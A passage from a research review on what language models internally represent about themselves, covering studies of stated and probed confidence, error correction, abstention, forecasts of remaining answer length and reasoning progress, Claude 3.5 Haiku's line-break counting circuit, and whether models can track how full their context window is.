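The effects were partial, so other mechanisms may also contribute. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one. Recovering a quarter of the lost confidence shows that the pathway exists, but is weak evidence that it dominates. The main pattern recurred in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with ratings from 0 to 100. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the newline worked, but overwriting it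 had no effect. Information about confidence built up over the written reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as at the newline, so the model probably had another copy available.

### Detecting and correcting mistakes

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* examines whether the same Gemma model can recognise its own mistakes. Gemma answered trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It always picked the most probable token, so a second answer couldn't differ from the first by chance.

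Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, log-probabilities did not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.481). Stated confidence did (0.737), and a probe at the newline did better (0.892 to 0.958, depending on the analysis). This is better evidence for a second-order signal than the variance result, because it concerns cases where the two accounts make different predictions. But these scores measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often wrong.

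The causal experiments again found more than one copy of the signal. Scrambling the answer almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the newline at layer 30 brought back about 74% of that ability, and restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 brought back nearly all of it. Overwriting the newline alone had no effect, but overwriting both positions did more damage in the middle layers than overwriting only the answer's last token, so the newline seems to act partly as a backup.

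The second attempt raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The newline probe predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614 on 856 cases. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.774.

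The study interprets this as a sign that the model represents whether it has the knowledge to fix a mistake. A simpler possibility is that the model, after rejecting its first answer, falls back on its next best guess, which is more likely to be right when the question has few plausible answers. The researchers controlled for an estimate of how likely the model was to know the answer, but that estimate doesn't measure how many plausible alternatives remain.

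### Deciding whether to answer

Confidence can also affect behaviour when nobody asks the model to check its work. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, first without and then with an extra option to decline. Its confidence in the first round, taken from corrected output probabilities, was the best predictor of which questions it declined in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

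GPT-4o's decisions to decline questions only loosely followed this confidence. It declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence ranked answers so well that if it had declined only the questions where it was least confident, it would have got roughly nine in ten of the others right.

The researchers then told the model to decline whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. If $C$ is GPT-4o's confidence in percent, the threshold at which it declined half the time was approximately

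$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = C$. At 80% confidence, the formula gives a $T_{50}$ of about 46%. So if GPT-4o was told to answer if it was more than 60% sure, it would usually decline a question it was 80% confident about. Still, both the instruction and the earlier confidence had large effects on its decisions. The same instruction barely affected Gemma, so the researchers had to choose a more effective wording from 20 paraphrases.

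Steering provides the causal evidence. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions, between the extremes of 7.0% and 66.5% reported earlier. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of steering's effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the change in confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of declining. Gemma declines whenever the second probability is larger, so this measure is almost the same as the decision itself. The 67% therefore doesn't settle the earlier doubt about what the steering changed.

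Probes trained on Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the corrected probabilities, and the information they captured about each was largely separate. In the trivia experiments, the equivalent position carried only a weak signal and had no effect on the rating. Multiple-choice questions probably differ because the model can evaluate the options before it chooses one. Probes at the end of the question, before the options, detected almost no signal. Activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so a signal that influences whether Gemma answers may be a poor indicator of whether it is right.

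### Why the stated number is often poor

Smaller models give much worse confidence ratings than Gemma 3 27B. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of their answers when simply asked for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B did so in 97.7% of its answers but got only 57.2% of trivia questions right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of probabilities for its first output token and 0.837 for a probe on its activations. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 2,000 examples marked right or wrong. The comparison with token probabilities is fairer, and it still shows that the model has information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

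Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that models store the confidence they state separately from their internal estimate of success. They trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5 7B would solve a problem, and another to predict the confidence it would state without solving it. The first probe explained 55% of the variance and the second 85%, but their directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. If they are right, the model could state high confidence even when its internal estimate of success is low.

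Noise can make two related directions look perpendicular, as with the directions that Cohen and colleagues compared. The result also depends on the method, since the similarity rose to 0.26 when Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations instead of comparing probe weights. It fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and also solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the reasoning can't have changed the activations, because they took them from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The prompt also asked for the rating first. The instruction to solve the problem may have changed the activations.

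They also used the first probe to correct the model's ratings. The probe estimated the chance of success on each mathematics problem, and the researchers steered the model until its stated confidence matched that estimate. This lowered calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5. The activations therefore contain a usable estimate, and steering can make the model state it. But the researchers used a probe to read the estimate, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can learn to read it on its own.

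Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. They measured the preference for high ratings as the average logit of six high numbers, such as 85 and 90, minus the average logit of six low ones, such as 10 and 20. They then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and focused on cases where this preference fell sharply, meaning that the model had been more confident in its mistake than in the correct answer.

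A small circuit, or set of connected components, accounted for most of the difference. Qwen has about 528,000 possible connections between components, and 3,000 of them were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing the 3,000 most important connections from either model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions. The circuit that retrieves facts shared only about three of its ten most important components with this one.

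To see what the circuit responds to, Zhao and colleagues tried several replacements for Qwen's wrong answers. One of these wrong answers was "architect", which Qwen had given when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
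| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The preference fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this circuit makes the model confident in whatever answer it gave, largely regardless of whether the answer is true. The conclusion applies to the cases they selected, where the correct answer had lowered confidence. When the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were completely different. The models may therefore have a second circuit that responds to the truth.

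Steering the ten most important components lowered Qwen's calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111, and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. This supports the claim that the components inflate the ratings, but Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, is an easier correction and brought Llama's error down to 0.008. The improvement from steering may come largely from lowering all the ratings, which wouldn't help a user tell good answers from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues did not report AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate the two.

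These circuits act at the last token before the rating, where Gemma 3 27B retrieves its stored signal. Plausibly, a fairly good evaluation reaches that position and later components then raise the number. Nobody has shown this directly, because the two studies used different models and neither traced both steps in the same one.

### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to give better confidence ratings, and registered his plan before collecting the evaluation data. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence was 95% if all ten were right and 5% if none were. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer along with the target confidence.

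The planned experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model's accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The plan had excluded questions where the most common answer was wrong, to avoid training the model on mistakes. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model, trained on the same answers with the targets shuffled, stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the trained model almost always stated either 95% or 5% confidence. It was right 77.1% of the time at 95% and 22.3% of the time at 5%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, possibly because training now included hundreds of wrong answers.

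Cacioli's targets are based on how many of the model's sampled answers were correct, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as coming from self-consistency, or how often the answers agree. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent but have a target of 5%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, as Kadavath and colleagues' models did with a separate output, and state the prediction. It doesn't show that the model learned to report how much its answers vary, and the new ratings might only track the difficulty of the question.

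### Forecasts of real events

A similar gap appears in models that predict news events. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which makes predictions from news articles in its prompt. Probes on its activations gave much better calibrated probabilities than its stated confidence, and the same was true of two GLM models. The probes were again trained on examples marked right or wrong. Rescaling the stated confidence on the same examples could also make it much better calibrated, so better calibration alone doesn't show that the activations contain more information.

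A second experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on calibration. Sarfati and colleagues removed articles from the prompt or added fabricated ones, and measured how much the model's forecasts changed. Changes in the probes' outputs correlated with changes in the forecasts at 0.57. When the researchers removed articles, changes in the written reasoning correlated with changes in the forecasts at only 0.22. The activations therefore reflect effects of the evidence that are often missing from the written reasoning.

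The researchers also made a forecasting model answer before it had written any reasoning. Its answer and stated confidence were mostly the same as those it gave after long reasoning. The confidence a model states after a long analysis may therefore depend little on that analysis.

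## Does a model track how much of its answer is left to write?

A signal that predicts the length of an answer is a natural candidate for a signal about the model itself, because length depends only on what the model does, while correctness also depends on the world. But length can also be partly predicted from the question, since a request for a proof is likely to get a longer answer than a request for the name of a capital city.

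A model stops writing when it produces a special end token, so the length of its response doesn't have to be set in advance. Its activations readily show how much it has already written. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions about length, found that probes at the last token of a response, where the total length is just the token's position, could read that length from layer 2 onwards. At the first token, probes could predict the total length only from around layer 10 onwards.

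The most thorough study of this forecast is by Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*. If an answer has $T$ tokens, including the end token, the remaining length after token $t$ is

$$r_t = T - t$$

The researchers trained two linear probes on activations from all layers of a frozen model. The completion-length probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict $T$. For later positions, the researchers subtracted one from this prediction for every token the model had written. The remaining-count probe uses the activations at each token of the answer to make a new prediction of $r_t$, so its forecast can rise as well as fall. They also included a constant guess, the median remaining length in the dataset.

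An invented four-token answer from the study shows how the three differ:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remaining length | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Constant guess | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Countdown from the first forecast | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Remaining-count probe | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The countdown correctly falls by one with each token, but any error in the first forecast remains until the end of the answer. If the remaining-count probe is more accurate than the countdown, activations during the answer contain information that the first forecast lacked.

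### Forecasts on school mathematics

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B. For Llama on GSM8K, the school word problems, the average errors in tokens were:

| Predictor | Before the answer | During the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Length and words of the prompt | 50.5 | – |
| Completion-length probe, then countdown | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Remaining-count probe | – | 36.6 |

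The constant guess does badly during the answer partly because it doesn't adjust for how many tokens the model has already written. The countdown does, so it is the more informative comparison, and the remaining-count probe still beats it by 7.4 tokens. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe always beat the constant guess. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 and did worse by more than a token in five.

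Before the answer begins, much of the signal about its length is in the wording of the question. The predictor that used only the prompt's length and words improved on the constant guess by 8.2 tokens, half of the completion-length probe's 16.4-token improvement. It was a linear model that counted words, and a better text encoder might close more of the gap with the probe, as text-based predictors of correctness sometimes do.

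Merzouk and colleagues had no equivalent text baseline for positions within the answer. A person reading along would also revise their forecast of the remaining length on reaching "So the final answer is", and the 7.4 tokens may come from recognising such stages. But the signal depends on more than the identity of the latest token. In Qwen3 4B, a probe on that token's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it, did far worse than a probe that used all the layers. Most of the improvement came in the middle third of the network.

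Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because random sampling produces answers of different lengths to the same prompt. The researchers drew ten new answers to each GSM8K question and found that their lengths typically differed from the median by 30 to 35 tokens. That is the lowest average error a forecast made from the prompt alone could have. The completion-length probe's error of 42.3 tokens is therefore within about 7 to 12 tokens of the best possible.

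A control probe trained on shuffled targets had an error of 66.5 or 67.6, depending on how the targets were shuffled, compared with 34.5 for a probe trained on the real targets in the same training run. The signal is also present in a larger model, Qwen3 32B, where the remaining-count probe had an error of 32.8 on GSM8K, compared with 85.8 for the constant guess.

All these results exclude answers that reached the 1,024-token limit. This removed less than 0.5% of Llama's answers on GSM8K, but 31% to 37.5% of them on OpenThoughts, a collection of long reasoning problems. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model can tell that an answer will reach the limit.

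### Moving a probe to another dataset

A probe that reads a general signal of remaining length should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with natural-language datasets and two artificial ones, in which the model only had to count up or down between zero and a given number. They counted a transfer as a success if the probe beat the constant guess for the new dataset. This standard is demanding because the guess is based on the new dataset's typical length, which the probe does not use.

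Probes trained on natural language succeeded in 29 of 44 transfers, compared with 2 of 28 for probes trained on counting. Both of the counting successes were from counting up to counting down. In the counting tasks, the number in the prompt fixes the length of the answer, so a probe can do well by using that number, which doesn't help with ordinary questions. The researchers suggest that varied questions force a probe to learn something more general.

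Even among the natural-language datasets, a probe trained on one did not always work on another. Llama's probe trained on OpenThoughts worked on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that the model answers with reasoning, but its error on GSM8K was 107.9 tokens, compared with 70.2 for the constant guess. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat the constant guess on GSM8K in only 2 of 6 attempts.

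These failures are hard to interpret because the researchers measured only the error in tokens. A probe that ranked positions almost perfectly by remaining length, but overestimated every length by 100 tokens, would count as a failure. Probes for correctness often keep their ranking on new questions, and correlations between predicted and true remaining length would show whether these probes do too.

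### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes interrupt themselves with "Wait" and start checking or redoing their work. If a probe's forecast of the remaining length responds to what is happening in the answer, it should rise at that point. The three main models rarely interrupt themselves on GSM8K, so Merzouk and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, which wrote the token "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 answers.

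The forecast rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait". It fell by 0.7 at other tokens matched for their position in the answer and the probe's accuracy on that answer. It rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and at 48% of the matched ones. In one answer, the model concluded that someone was 25 years old, then wrote "Wait - that can't be right". The forecast rose from 71 to 277 tokens, still far below the 802 that remained.

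The jump may be a response to the word "Wait" itself. Long passages usually follow the word, so a probe trained on such text could learn to add about 70 tokens whenever it appears. The matched tokens don't rule this out because they are all different words. The researchers acknowledge this problem. It could be addressed by testing whether the jump is bigger when the model goes on to write more, or by looking for a rise when the model changes course without using the word.

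All 55 cases also come from the half of the answers on which the probe was least accurate, so the jump is clearest where the forecasts are poor.

### Making answers longer or shorter

To see whether the direction affects what the model does, Merzouk and colleagues added the probe's weights for one layer to Llama's activations at every position while it answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Negative strengths should make the answers shorter and positive ones longer. The average lengths, in tokens, were:

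| Layer | −8 | −4 | No steering | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

At layer 24 of 32, answer length increased steadily with steering strength, from 155 to 283 tokens, and few answers reached the limit. The unsteered model assigned fairly high probability to the steered text, which suggests the text remained coherent, although the researchers didn't check whether the answers were still right.

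Steering at the other two layers gave less sensible results. At layer 8, a small push towards longer answers made them shorter, and the unsteered model assigned the 22-token answers such low probability that they were probably garbled. At layer 16, the same small push made two thirds of the answers reach the limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and its range of strengths after seeing these results, so the clean result there is partly due to selection.

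The experiment also lacks a basic control, adding a random direction of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction. Negative strengths shorten answers and positive ones lengthen them, which counts in favor of a specific effect. But many directions could do that, such as one for a chatty style or one that makes the end token less likely.

Other researchers have changed length with directions unrelated to counting tokens. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) took a long and a short piece of reasoning for a single problem and used the difference in their activations as a steering direction. This direction lengthened or shortened the reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* similarly uses a direction that separates quick from deliberate thinking.

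Steering shows that the direction can influence length, but not whether Llama normally uses it. A better test would be to remove the natural variation along the direction while the model writes ordinary answers. If the model then stopped too early or ran on, its normal computation would probably depend on the signal. Merzouk and colleagues did not run this test, and they describe the question as open.

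### Progress through a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons at length before answering, users may care more about the fraction completed than the number of tokens left. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) labeled each token in a piece of reasoning with its relative position, from 0 to 1. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the last layer of two distilled DeepSeek models. A small neural network did no better than the probe, but a network that also used earlier activations did better and produced a fairly smooth progress bar.

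They also steered with the probe's own weights:

$$\theta^{\top}(h + \alpha\theta) = \theta^{\top}h + \alpha\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Adding $\alpha\theta$ therefore always raises the measured progress by the same amount. On a problem about seating eight people at a round table, the unsteered model was still going back over its earlier reasoning after 2,048 tokens, while the steered model gave the correct answer (720) after 806 tokens.

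Eisenstadt and colleagues take such results as evidence that the model uses its estimate of progress, but their choice of layer weakens that conclusion. They made the change after all the attention layers, just before the model converts the activation into scores for the next token. A fixed addition there raises some tokens' scores and lowers others', by amounts that stay roughly the same from one step to the next. If it lowers the scores of words such as "Wait" and raises those of words such as "Final", the reasoning will be shorter whether or not the model has any estimate of its progress.

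A probe can also predict relative position well from only the number of tokens written so far and the usual length of reasoning. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, compared their probes with baselines of this kind. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The best probe for Qwen3 4B was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and was off by 1.1 parts on average. Its accuracy fell to 21.2% on reasoning of more than 16,000 tokens, which was longer than any in its training data.

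On separate mathematics problems, the best probe for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, had an average error of 15.7 percentage points. Dividing the token's position by the average length of reasoning on those problems gave an error of 18.5 points. For Qwen3 0.6B, the errors were 19.2 and 23.7 points. The probes' advantage is real but small, and somewhat inflated because these are the best of six probes for each model. Token position and typical length therefore account for most of what looks like a sense of progress.

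Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained models to estimate, as a percentage, how far through their reasoning they were. The researchers hid some of the earlier estimates during training to stop the models from extrapolating from them. The best model, Qwen3 4B, was off by 16.1 points on mathematics. Chance explains little of this error. When the researchers restarted the original Qwen3 4B eight times from the same point in its reasoning, the different endings changed the true percentage by only 2.7 points on average.

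Predicting the total length at the start of the reasoning is harder still. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried it on 12 kinds of task, with Qwen3 32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. A probe's predictions from early activations were unreliable on most tasks, though two tasks looked like exceptions. In one of them, the model worked through a list item by item to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. The length of the reasoning followed the length of the input, which is directly available to the model. The probe failed on another task, in which the model had to decide whether two points lie on the same loop and the length of the reasoning depended on the path between them.

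This result is closer than it seems to the one in *How Much is Left?*, which forecast answer length from the last token of the prompt. On ordinary questions, those forecasts were also rough, with errors 57% to 88% as large as the constant guess's. The very accurate forecasts were for counting tasks, where the length can be worked out from the prompt. The chat models in that study also wrote fairly short, conventional solutions, whereas Qwen3 32B's reasoning ran to more than 10,000 characters and could include false starts that can't be predicted from the question.

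The number of tokens left can also differ from the amount of work left, because reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they find it. *ROM* (2026) marked the end of the first correct solution in each of Qwen3 8B's attempts at mathematics problems, and trained a probe to distinguish the text before this point from the text after it. The probe's AUROC was 0.928, while a classifier given only the token's position did no better than chance. The probe's score also rose sharply at the boundary rather than gradually through the reasoning. The activations therefore seem to indicate that the model has reached a solution, even though it may still have a lot to write.

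### How a network can compute what remains

None of these studies shows how a model would calculate a remaining amount. The best-understood example of such a calculation is predicting line breaks when continuing a document with lines of fixed width. The model receives tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain, so it must work out how many characters are left on the line and whether the next word will fit.

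Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates whether the next word will fit on the current line (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*). They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the line breaks well at every width. In one example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so Haiku breaks the line.

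The model first estimates how many characters the current line contains. Several attention heads in the first two layers add up contributions from the tokens since the last line break, roughly four characters per token with a correction for long and short ones. A linear probe after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation.

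The curve can fit many positions into a small space while keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very large activations or very small gaps. The curve also makes the count easy to compare with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve at the previous line breaks.

An attention head makes this comparison. It attends from one token to another according to the dot product of two lists of numbers, one computed from each token. A circle gives a simplified picture of how this works. Suppose the model stores a count $i$ as the point at angle $\omega i$ and a line width $k$ as the point at angle $\omega k$. If the head rotates the count by a further angle $\omega\varepsilon$, the dot product is

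$$\cos\bigl(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

This is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain ($k - i = \varepsilon$). The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the end of the line is near, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$ and would keep growing, with no peak near the boundary.

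Haiku uses several of these heads, each with a different offset. One head alone gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

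Gurnee and colleagues also confirmed that the model uses these numbers. Erasing the dimensions that hold the character count harmed predictions of line breaks but had little effect on predictions of other tokens. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the one for a different count changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum", as did changing the number of characters remaining.

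The researchers could also mislead the model by inserting text. In listings of code changes, the symbols "@@" can mark a new place to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Putting "@@" in the middle of ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, whose probability had been 0.79. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

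This evidence is much stronger than any for remaining output, because it traces the quantity from the input to the decision that depends on it. But the space left on a line can be calculated from the text, which contains both the line's width and its current length. To calculate how much of an answer is left in the same way, a model would have to estimate the answer's total length.

It is also unclear how far the geometry generalises. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, looked for the character-counting curve in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for four other quantities, such as code indentation depth and the number of open brackets. In two Gemma models and Qwen3 4B, they found clean curves for quantities that the model can compute from individual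 tokens. Quantities that require combining information across positions, or extracting meaning, had more complicated or incoherent representations. Remaining output length is one of these harder quantities, so a clean curve for it would be somewhat surprising.

### Length without the words

A model could represent roughly how much it will write without having chosen the words, and the evidence suggests that it usually hasn't chosen them. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token that a model would write a given number of steps later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of the three models did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. Xu and colleagues found a similar decline within chains of reasoning.

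Rhyme is an exception. After a model reads the first line of a couplet, probes at the line break can often predict the word that will end the second line, about eight tokens later. The rhyme narrows the choice, and the largest model in each of three families showed a clear signal. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the best layer, Gemma 3 27B's second line switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never switched. Those two models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though a probe could read it at the line break.

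The same could be true of remaining length. A forecast of it may be readable at every token because the model has related information, such as the type of problem and the stage of the solution. But whether the model stops may depend on something more immediate, such as having just written the final answer.

### Progress in diffusion models

Some language models don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a block of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in an order that it partly chooses. Progress has a simple definition here. If $M_t$ of the $L$ positions are still masked at step $t$, then

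$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{M_t}{L}$$

LLaDA and Dream, two large diffusion language models, do not receive the current step as an input, but Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, found that both models represent their progress. Small neural networks could estimate this progress, $\tau$, from the activation at a single position. The estimates explained more than half of the variance in $\tau$ at every layer of LLaDA, and the method worked almost as well at positions the model had already filled in as at masked ones.

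The researchers then shifted the activations from the average for the current stage to the average for another stage. Shifting them towards a later stage made LLaDA more confident in its predictions, and shifting them towards an earlier one made it less confident. Unlike the study of remaining output length, this one included a control, which used shifts of the same size in random directions. These had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the predictions about half as much. Two dimensions were enough to reproduce the effect.

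That control shows that the direction is special, but the direction may not represent progress itself. A diffusion model is normally more certain at later stages because it has more filled-in text to go on. The average activations at two stages therefore differ in certainty as well as in progress, and swapping them could change the certainty directly. The results by layer fit this explanation. Steering had its strongest effect near the end of the network, where activations are close to becoming predictions. When Rulli and colleagues changed the signal at layer 6, later layers mostly restored it, and the effects were hardly different from those of random directions.

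That correction suggests that the model keeps recalculating its progress from the text, which it can do because the text contains masks it can count. An ordinary language model's input doesn't mark where its answer will end, so any estimate of how much is left has to be a prediction.

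## Does a model know how full its context window is?

A long task fits in the context window if it needs no more tokens than the window has left. If a model has used $n$ tokens of a window of $W$ tokens and needs $r$ more to finish, the condition is

$$r \le W - n$$

Nobody can count $r$ in advance. It includes the rest of the model's output, whose length Merzouk and colleagues could partly predict with probes, and any documents and tool results the model has yet to read. A model could work out the number of tokens used, $n$, from its position in the text. The limit, $W$, is not in the text unless someone puts it there, though the model may have learned a usual value in training.

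A model that has used 150,000 tokens has filled 75% of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token window. If the same model can run with either limit and nothing in its input reveals which, its activations are identical in both cases, so no probe could tell which limit applies.

A limit learned in training can also be wrong. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a 200,000-token window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a million-token window for Sonnet 4.6. A model that learned its window size from descriptions of its predecessor could be wrong by a factor of five.

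### Working out the count from position

Without position information, a single attention layer would treat the earlier tokens as an unordered collection. *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024), a paper on extending context windows, divides the usual ways of encoding position into absolute and relative ones. Absolute codes, which GPT-3 used, give the model each token's position directly by adding a list of numbers specific to that position to the token's own numbers. Relative codes, which most current models use, provide only the distance between two tokens.

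The rotary position embedding (RoPE) is a common relative code. It rotates the two lists of numbers that attention compares, $q$ from the current token and $k$ from an earlier one, by angles proportional to the tokens' positions. For positions $i$ and $j$, and a rotation $R$, their dot product is

$$(R_{i\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{j\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(j-i)\theta}\,k$$

Only the distance $j - i$ remains, so tokens at positions 60 and 50 give the same result as tokens at positions 100,060 and 100,050 if $q$ and $k$ are the same.

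A model can still recover its absolute position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proved that even a transformer with no position codes can do so in its first layer, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far, and the value it averages is 1 for the marker that starts the text and 0 for every other token. At position $t$ its output is $1/t$, which later parts of the network can convert into a count. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them.

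This method also becomes imprecise in long texts. Moving from position 10 to 11 changes $1/t$ from 0.100 to 0.091, which is easy to detect. At position 150,000, one more token changes it by only about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, neighbouring values near $1/150{,}000$ correspond to positions about 670 tokens apart. A model could combine several signals to get a better estimate, but an exact count would be hard to maintain.

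Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found a similar fading in three model families that use RoPE. They measured how much additional variation in attention is explained by absolute position once the distance between tokens is accounted for. In Llama 3.2 3B, this additional share was 0.296 for the first five positions and 0.003 for positions 200 to 255. Much of the effect arises because attention weights must add up to 1, so each new token changes the weights of the others, and this change is much larger when there are three tokens than when there are 200. The longest texts in the study had only 768 tokens.

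Activations can differ with position over much longer distances. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) repeated the same text 64 times at intervals of 2,048 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens in all. RoPE introduced differences between the copies' activations, and these grew through the layers. This doesn't show that a model could read an accurate token count from its activations. Some of the difference may also come from the repetition, since later copies have more copies before them.

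Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a learned character count to predict line breaks. Probes that chose among counts from 1 to 150 had a typical error of about 5 characters, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the features for higher counts covered wider ranges. If a model's token count lost precision in the same way, it would be very rough at 150,000 tokens.

Models may also gain little from learning such a count. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it learned to predict line breaks. Its representation of the character count appeared as its predictions became accurate. Removing that part of the activations had no effect early in training but was increasingly harmful later. Counting characters helps a model predict line breaks, but in most long documents the next word rarely depends on whether it is the 150,000th or the 160,000th.

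### Asking for the count

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report $n$. They had built agents that edit their own context as if it were a file, which works best if the agents can tell when their context is getting long. They gave three models the same 50 inputs of varying length and asked how many tokens the context contained.

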